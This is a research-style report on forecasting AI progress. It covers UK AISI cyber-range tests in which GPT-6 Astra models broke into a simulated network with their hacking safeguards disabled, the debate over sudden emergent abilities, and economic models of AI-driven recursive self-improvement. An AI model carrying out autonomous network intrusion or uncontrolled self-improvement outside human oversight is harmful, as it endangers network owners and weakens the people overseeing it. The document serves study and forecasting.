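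Todd thought Mythos Preview was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times the size. A company can produce a jump by doing its next few years of scaling at once, but it can't keep doing so.

### Hacking skills ahead of the trend

The clearest exceptions to gradual progress are in computer security. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. A seven-month lead is tiny by AI Impacts' standard, but it leaves companies that much less time to fix their software.

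In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of security tasks AI could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, measured at 80% reliability, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* noted that AISI could not yet tell whether the two models marked a new trend or a single jump.

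AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network where AISI had deliberately left a way in. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger defences and no intentional way in.

*AISI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

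Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nobody was defending the network, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. A configuration error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, although that also meant it had fewer ways in.

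AISI added that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the apparent jump from never succeeding to always succeeding may partly reflect the limits AISI set. AISI also called the results a lower bound on what the models can do, since they might also manage harder networks.

*Irregular's Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two OpenAI models on several kinds of security task, using more finely graded tests. The tests show a large improvement from a starting score above zero.

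| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | 27% | 59% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels evidently don't match how hard the tasks are for models. Still, Sol could already complete about a quarter of the full attacks. Zero Energy gives no credit for partial progress, and all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look abrupt.

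Astra scored only four points higher than Sol on the Epoch index. At 1.4 points a month, that is about three months of progress, and the models came out roughly two months apart. So a nearly ordinary gain in the average accompanied a change from no successes to 11 out of 11 on a task that matters to governments. Christiano can fairly say that the slightly worse model came first, but that was little help to AISI, which had meant its range to stay difficult for some time.

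### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, how likely it was that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

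AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in.

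The individual predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress on SWE-bench, but they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

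Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring a leap in 2025, and that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. In Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically.

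Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake a few months later. In January 2026 she predicted a best 50% horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written by March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. The working week that Faisal reports for November is close to her upper figure, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

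Cotra had started from the long-run trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours, and raised that figure slightly in case the recent speed-up was real. That was a reasonable way to treat a few noisy measurements, but it failed because the recent trend proved more accurate. Greenblatt's possible leap in 2025, by contrast, had required progress to depart from the recent trend.

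## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it repeatedly broke into a simulated network that Sol had never broken into. By 2022, researchers had noticed the same pattern in much smaller models, whose average performance improved smoothly while particular skills seemed to appear suddenly. They have argued ever since about how much of this suddenness is real and how much comes from how the tests are scored.

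### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final errors:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the average error per piece of text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of pieces of training text. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because several words can sensibly follow most sentences. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training. The best fit had *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. These errors use natural logarithms, so an error of 1 equals about 1.44 bits.

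DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion pieces of text, for which the formula gives an error of 1.99. Hoffmann's team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives it an error of 1.94. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

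A drop of about 3% in the error came with a large improvement on the exam. The formula predicts the drop in error, but not how well a model will do at exams, addition or hacking.

It also implies that further gains require large increases in scale. Halving the second term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so halving all the avoidable error takes about 90 times the compute.

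Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that scaling laws have held as model size grew a millionfold. They add that the laws are observed regularities and could break down at larger scales. Even the error is harder to predict far ahead. Hoffmann and colleagues saw their curve bend slightly as models grew, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's forecasts get worse as the gap in compute widens.

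### The first reports of sudden abilities

A model can improve greatly at one skill while its average error barely changes. Suppose three-digit addition makes up one millionth of the training text, and a larger model cuts its error on those sums from 5 to 0. The average falls by 0.000005, too little to see on a chart. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than the average for a season.

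Ganguli's team, at Anthropic, collected three examples from other developers' models:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam (Gopher), where guessing gives 25% | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (Google) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

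A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced what became the usual definition, which is that an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper lists dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models also rose sharply, but at 68 billion parameters and about five times as much compute. The size at which a skill appears therefore depends on the model family as well as the skill.

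Flat performance as models grow can mislead experts too. In a test called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed, mostly because it was larger.

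These curves have few points, though. Ganguli's addition example has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise from 8% to 80% could have been sudden or gradual.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the sudden jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score rises.

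Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of success is the accuracy on each step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 80% lifts the final score only a little above zero, but a gain half as large, from 80% to 95%, adds 49 points.

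The same calculation links the score to the scaling law. If a model's error on each piece of the answer is *ℓ*, it gets that piece right with probability e^(−*ℓ*) and all *k* pieces right with probability e^(−*kℓ*). A smooth fall in *ℓ* therefore produces a steep rise in the score, and a longer answer makes the rise steeper. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes are not, but the formula roughly matched their results.

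"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when each answer was marked right or wrong, but the same answers showed smooth improvement when scored by how many symbols would have to change to correct them.

They also made the tests longer, because a short test can't distinguish very low accuracy from zero. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a 200-question test. On the longer tests, even the smallest models did better than chance.

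Schaeffer's team then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests and the source of many of Wei's examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of scoring. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit on multiple-choice questions only when the model rates the right option most probable. Under the second, a model that raised the right option from 24% to 27% could overtake a wrong option at 26% and go from no credit to full credit. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing strict enough scoring methods.

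Wei and colleagues had already found that, in six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' error on the correct answers was falling while their scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

The critique explains much of the 2022 evidence, so a score that suddenly rises above zero is no longer good evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

### When only the final result counts

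In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reply that people often care about all-or-nothing results. A program that is 95% correct is of little use if the last 5% stops it from running, and an attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to reach a database doesn't get the data.

Schaeffer's argument is still useful in such cases, because a developer who measures the separate steps can anticipate the jump. If accuracy per step has risen from 70% to 80% to 87% over three generations, the rate of complete success has risen from 3% to 11% to 25%, and the next generation will probably do much better. Irregular's graded security tests provided this kind of information about Sol, which could already complete some attacks.

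But somebody has to divide the task into steps first. That is easy with addition but much harder with a research project or a novel attack, where two successful attempts may share hardly any steps.

### Jumps that survive better scoring

Some of the suddenness remains even when scoring credits gradual improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by training error instead of size. Models with the same error did about equally well on 12 tests, whether they were large and trained briefly or small and trained for a long time.

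On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the error fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K), models performed at chance until the error fell to about 2.2. Du's team rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the right option, a smooth measure, and the threshold remained.

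Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the change looks more like a bend in the curve than a jump. The bend could still surprise a forecaster, because nothing in the flat part of the curve shows where it will come. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to that training text and that way of splitting it into tokens, so other developers can't assume it holds for their own models.

Snell and colleagues found similar bends under smooth scoring on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Schaeffer's explanation therefore covers many cases but not all.

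Chance in training may explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Training starts from random parameters, so two models of the same size and design can turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small models from different random starts. On some tasks the copies split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't, with few in between.

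Suppose 20% of the copies learn a skill at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the one after. The average over many copies rises smoothly, but a developer who trains one model at each size sees the skill appear suddenly, at a size that depends partly on luck. This pattern also held when Zhao's team used smooth measures of error. Companies can hardly afford to train their largest model ten times, so they usually see only one result.

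In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the inner workings of models as such skills appeared. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, given the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, the model should predict 9.

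Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between random starts. When a model learned it, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

The cause seems to be attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words affect the next prediction. A model has many attention units, called heads. Before the jump, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, some picked out the previous number and others the matching place in the earlier sequence. When Baherwani's team put the later attention patterns of the 16 most important heads into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy recovered most of the missing performance.

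This is the best evidence here that some jumps are real changes in the model, but it comes from simple tasks and very small models. A complicated ability such as running a research project presumably depends on hundreds of smaller skills. It may improve quite smoothly if each of those skills arrives at its own random time, but it may improve suddenly if they all depend on one missing skill.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

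Predicting test scores is harder than predicting training error. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the models' error fell. Scores on the other 28 were noisy, fell, went up and down, showed no trend or jumped. Small choices in how the experiments were set up also affected the trends. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options.

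That 39% is probably too pessimistic as a measure of what anyone can predict. Lourie's team tested for one simple kind of trend and counted S-shaped curves as irregular. Researchers at Apple got much better results by using a curve that can bend and by keeping their training recipe fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They found that accuracy *Q* (adjusted for guessing where necessary) follows

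−log *Q* = *a* / *C*^*α*

where *C* is training compute and *a* and *α* differ from test to test. Suppose a model scores 25% and the exponent is 0.25. Sixteen times the compute halves the left-hand side, which takes the square root of the score and raises it to 50%. Another sixteenfold increase raises it to about 71%.

The Apple team predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used in the fit, and its predictions were off by two points on average. But the team used only models that already scored at least five points above chance. The method can therefore forecast how quickly an existing ability will improve, but it can't forecast abilities that haven't appeared yet.

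Snell and colleagues tried to solve that harder problem in 2024 by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher training error than an ordinary one, so its bend comes earlier, and more examples move it earlier still. They measured how the bend moved as they changed the number of examples, then extrapolated back to the handful that fit in a prompt. In some cases, using only models that still performed at chance, they could predict that an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more compute.

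The newest method, from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), gives small models a fraction of a worked solution, for example by hiding the rest of the words. Without this help, models in the family tested scored near zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about 10²² calculations. With half the words visible, models trained with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

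Accuracy rose smoothly both with the size of the hint and with compute. The team therefore fitted one S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the two:

*β*₁ log₁₀ *C* + *β*₂ *H* + *β*₃

To predict the score without help, they set *H* to zero. Suppose that, according to the weights, a tenfold increase in compute improves the score as much as showing the model another 20% of the solution. A model that gets half the problems right when shown 60% of the solution should then need three tenfold increases, or 1,000 times the compute, to get half right without help.

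In the best test, the team used models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³. A stronger model gave the small models hints by influencing their choice of words. The prediction was within three points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law was off by 13 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

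Bengio and colleagues put the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the three methods would look this far ahead:

| Method | Largest increase in compute | Time at fivefold growth a year | Works before the ability appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, fine-tuning | 4 times | 10 months | Yes, in some cases |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct fit | 6.7 times | 14 months | No |
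| van Adrichem and colleagues, hints | 1,000 times | 4.3 years | Yes |

The result in the last row is a real advance, but it doesn't show that the method can give four years' warning about the most advanced models. The largest model in that experiment used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest training runs of 2025. The researchers also already had its score, so they were testing their method on a past result. GSM8K consists of short problems with known solutions. Van Adrichem's team hopes to extend the method to long tasks in which a model works as an agent, where hints may be harder to design.

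All of these methods also need a test. If nobody has thought to test for a skill, no curve will show it coming.

### Abilities that arrive after training

A scaling law describes a model at the end of training, but the same model can become much more capable afterwards. One of the clearest examples is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Wei and colleagues reported that on mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ calculations or more. In those models, changing the prompt brought a gain that people might otherwise have expected from a bigger model.

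The size at which a model can add large numbers depends heavily on how it is trained and prompted. With ordinary prompting, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to do four- and five-digit sums. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out their working, doing so began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters, a model size more than 4,000 times smaller. The comparison isn't exact, because the LaMDA models had special training.

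The likely reason is that a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes. A sum with many carries may need more steps in a row than the model has layers. If the model writes down each carry, it can read it back and use it in the next step.

Developers have since built this into reasoning models, which write long chains of steps without being prompted to, and reinforcement learning has made those steps more reliable. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a model can improve after its release if someone gives it more computing time per question. Training compute, which many forecasts and some regulations rely on, is then a weaker indicator of what the model can do.

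Tools can improve results even more abruptly. A model that gets each digit of a long multiplication right 90% of the time will usually get a ten-digit answer wrong. If the developer lets it run a short program, it will almost always be right, even though its parameters haven't changed. The software around a model can also change its performance in this way, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

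People can also discover abilities that a model already had. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. A developer's tests before release can therefore show that a model has a dangerous skill, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

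### How far ahead the experts can see

In February 2026, Bengio's group, which included more than 100 experts, concluded that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific abilities will appear. The experts disagreed about how unpredictable the jumps are and whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The hint experiments came out nine months later and are a reason for somewhat more optimism about forecasting, at least for abilities that people can already test.

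The inputs to AI training are easier to forecast than the abilities that result. The report projected that the compute used in the largest training runs could grow another 125-fold by 2030 before chips, energy or data became limiting. Its forecast of what AI systems would be able to do with that compute was much less certain. It described four outcomes for 2030 as plausible, from a halt in progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work, and found little agreement on which was most likely.

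One forecast in the report has already proved far too low. Experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2027, and 75% by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. The test was well known and researchers followed its scores closely, so this should have been one of the easier abilities to predict.

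## Whether self-improvement would keep accelerating

Forecasts of AI progress usually assume that people will keep doing the research. If AI did it instead, progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement added more research effort than the next improvement required. This is the most disputed premise in the case for recursive improvement, and since 2025 several groups have tried to quantify it. They use an equation that economists use to explain why industries need more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

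### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much work, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then *A* grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

The constant *δ* sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent *λ* accounts for some researchers duplicating one another's work when more of them work in parallel. Doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress if *λ* is 1, but raises it by only 41% if *λ* is 0.5.

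The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* were zero, a staff of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every month. If *β* is 0.5, that staff's monthly percentage gain halves by the time the software is four times as efficient. A human staff therefore has to keep growing to maintain a steady pace.

AI researchers don't have this problem to the same degree, because better software lets a company run more of them. If the company has an amount of compute *C* for running them, its research labour is *C* × *A*. Putting that in place of *L* gives

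d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*). If *C* stays fixed, progress accelerates when *λ* is greater than *β* and slows down when *λ* is smaller. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

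### What small differences do

Suppose the first doubling takes six months, which is about the pace Eth and Davidson estimated for human-led research in 2025. With compute fixed, the equation gives these results:

| *λ* − *β* | Length of each doubling | Fifth doubling | Total gain after two years | Model's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% of the last | 2.6 months | 103-fold | About 32 months |
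| 0.1 | 93% of the last | 4.5 months | 23-fold | About 90 months |
| 0 | Same as the last | 6 months | 16-fold | None |
| −0.2 | 15% longer than the last | 10.4 months | 10-fold | None |

The limit is the date at which the equation makes *A* infinite. The first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 93.3% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 6 / (1 − 0.933), or about 90 months. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, so the equation has to stop being accurate before then.

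A difference of 0.2 in one exponent moves the limit by almost five years, and no one can measure these exponents that precisely. During the first two years, the 0.1 case looks a lot like ordinary exponential growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* similarly argues that explosive growth in the whole economy may take many decades to show if the feedback is only just strong enough to produce it.

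The starting speed also matters. If AI researchers began by cutting the doubling time to one month, all the times in the table would be a sixth as long. The 0.1 case would then reach its limit after 15 months, and even the slowing case would bring about a 167-fold gain in the first year.

More chips also help, and self-improvement can multiply their effect even when it is too weak to accelerate by itself. Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.8. Progress then slows down if compute is fixed, but if compute doubles every year, progress settles at three doublings of efficiency a year.

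### Estimates from earlier software

Researchers cannot yet observe a company where AI does all the research, so they estimate the exponents from human research. The published estimates are easy to confuse because papers define *r* differently. In Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles, which equals *λ*/*β*. In Ord's paper, *r* is the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both are above 1 when progress accelerates, but their values can differ. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is one third, Eth and Davidson's *r* is 3 and Ord's is about 1.67.

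If *r* in Eth and Davidson's sense were 3 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Across algorithms of all kinds, for example, the typical rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so *r* comes out at around 4. They give little weight to that figure, because counting programmers is a poor way to measure research on algorithms. Most of their other estimates come from Epoch AI:

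| Field | Central estimate of *r* = *λ*/*β* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and allocation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of these are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant, the range was 0.8 to 2.4.

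Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate for two reasons. Improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting, multiply the gains from training itself. AI also learns to do new things, which efficiency measures mostly don't include. They thought each could be worth up to a factor of two, and their best guess was 1 to 4. Those factors are judgments, and without them the evidence for acceleration would be much weaker.

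Eth and Davidson also lowered their estimate because the supply of chips grew throughout the period they studied. Researchers could run more experiments every year and pick up easy improvements each time models reached a new size. Neither would continue if the supply of chips were fixed. Their best guess for that case is 0.5 to 2. If *λ* is 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last at 0.5, and 71% as long at 2.

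### Whether labour can replace compute

The growth equation includes the compute that runs AI researchers, but not the compute they need for experiments. A million researchers with no compute to test their ideas might achieve very little. But they might also design experiments so well that they need fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard formula from economics to combine research compute *K* and labour *L* into a single amount of research effort:

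*F* = [*γK*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

Here *γ* is the weight on compute, and *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose the two have equal weight, and a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute. If *σ* is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If *σ* is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

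The condition for an explosion therefore depends on *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, compute is no obstacle in the long run, and *λ* still has to exceed *β*. If *σ* is exactly 1, (1 − *γ*)*λ* has to exceed *β*, which is harder. If *σ* is below 1, *β* has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

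They estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily swap labour for compute, it should buy much more compute per worker when wages rise relative to the price of chips. They got a *σ* of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations. At that value, doubling the relative cost of labour would raise compute per worker about sixfold. Compute and labour would then be good substitutes, and an explosion would be possible.

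But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's best model, and the best models have been growing. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, and estimated *σ* at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

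The two versions give different results because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages because models grew so quickly. Companies bought a lot more computing as its relative price fell, as they would if it could replace workers. But they also spent more on experiments as the relative price of each one rose, which suggests that they couldn't use workers instead.

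Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a very different ratio, citing an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu also had to piece together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

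The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that if better software let researchers train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. They add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Under Whitfill and Wu's second version, better software doesn't help in this way, because it makes the frontier model more powerful by the same factor as the experiment. Small experiments would therefore have to remain informative about much larger models, and for some kinds of improvement they probably would not.

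### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and eight other economists published a different approach in July 2026 and revised it in September. They wanted to know whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself while people still did part of the work. They follow a gain around the loop and multiply three effects:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

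The first term is *λ*/*β* again. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. They assume that efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have each tripled every year, which makes the term equal to 1. A value of 1 means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

The last term comes from the slope of Epoch AI's capability index against training compute. That slope is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds around 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise effort by about 15%.

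There is almost no direct evidence on the middle term. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code. At that time, estimates of how much AI sped up engineering were not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher on the index, and Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

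Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Productivity also tends to rise more at individual tasks than in research as a whole, because research needs chips as well as people. Both are reasons to think the loop is weaker than the 9% figure suggests.

The first term could push the answer the other way. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. One of the newer estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, which covers every stage of development, is tenfold a year. The index tests finished models, so an estimate covering every stage is arguably the better match. Putting it into their formula changes the result considerably:

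| Research speed-up over 16 points | Loop strength if efficiency triples yearly | Loop strength if it grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 12 times | 1.01 | 2.12 |

The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1. With the fourfold gain, replacing a single input raises the strength from about 0.5 to above 1.

Research effort may also be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows ninefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return to research falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 30% a point.

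In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is probably right, mainly because the fourfold figure is generous. But the calculation is too uncertain to show how far away the threshold is.

### Why an acceleration might fizzle out

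Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it, because AI will help with some parts of research more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each costing $50 million, and that AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls by nearly half, from $100 million to $50.5 million, but almost all of the remaining cost comes from the process that AI didn't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

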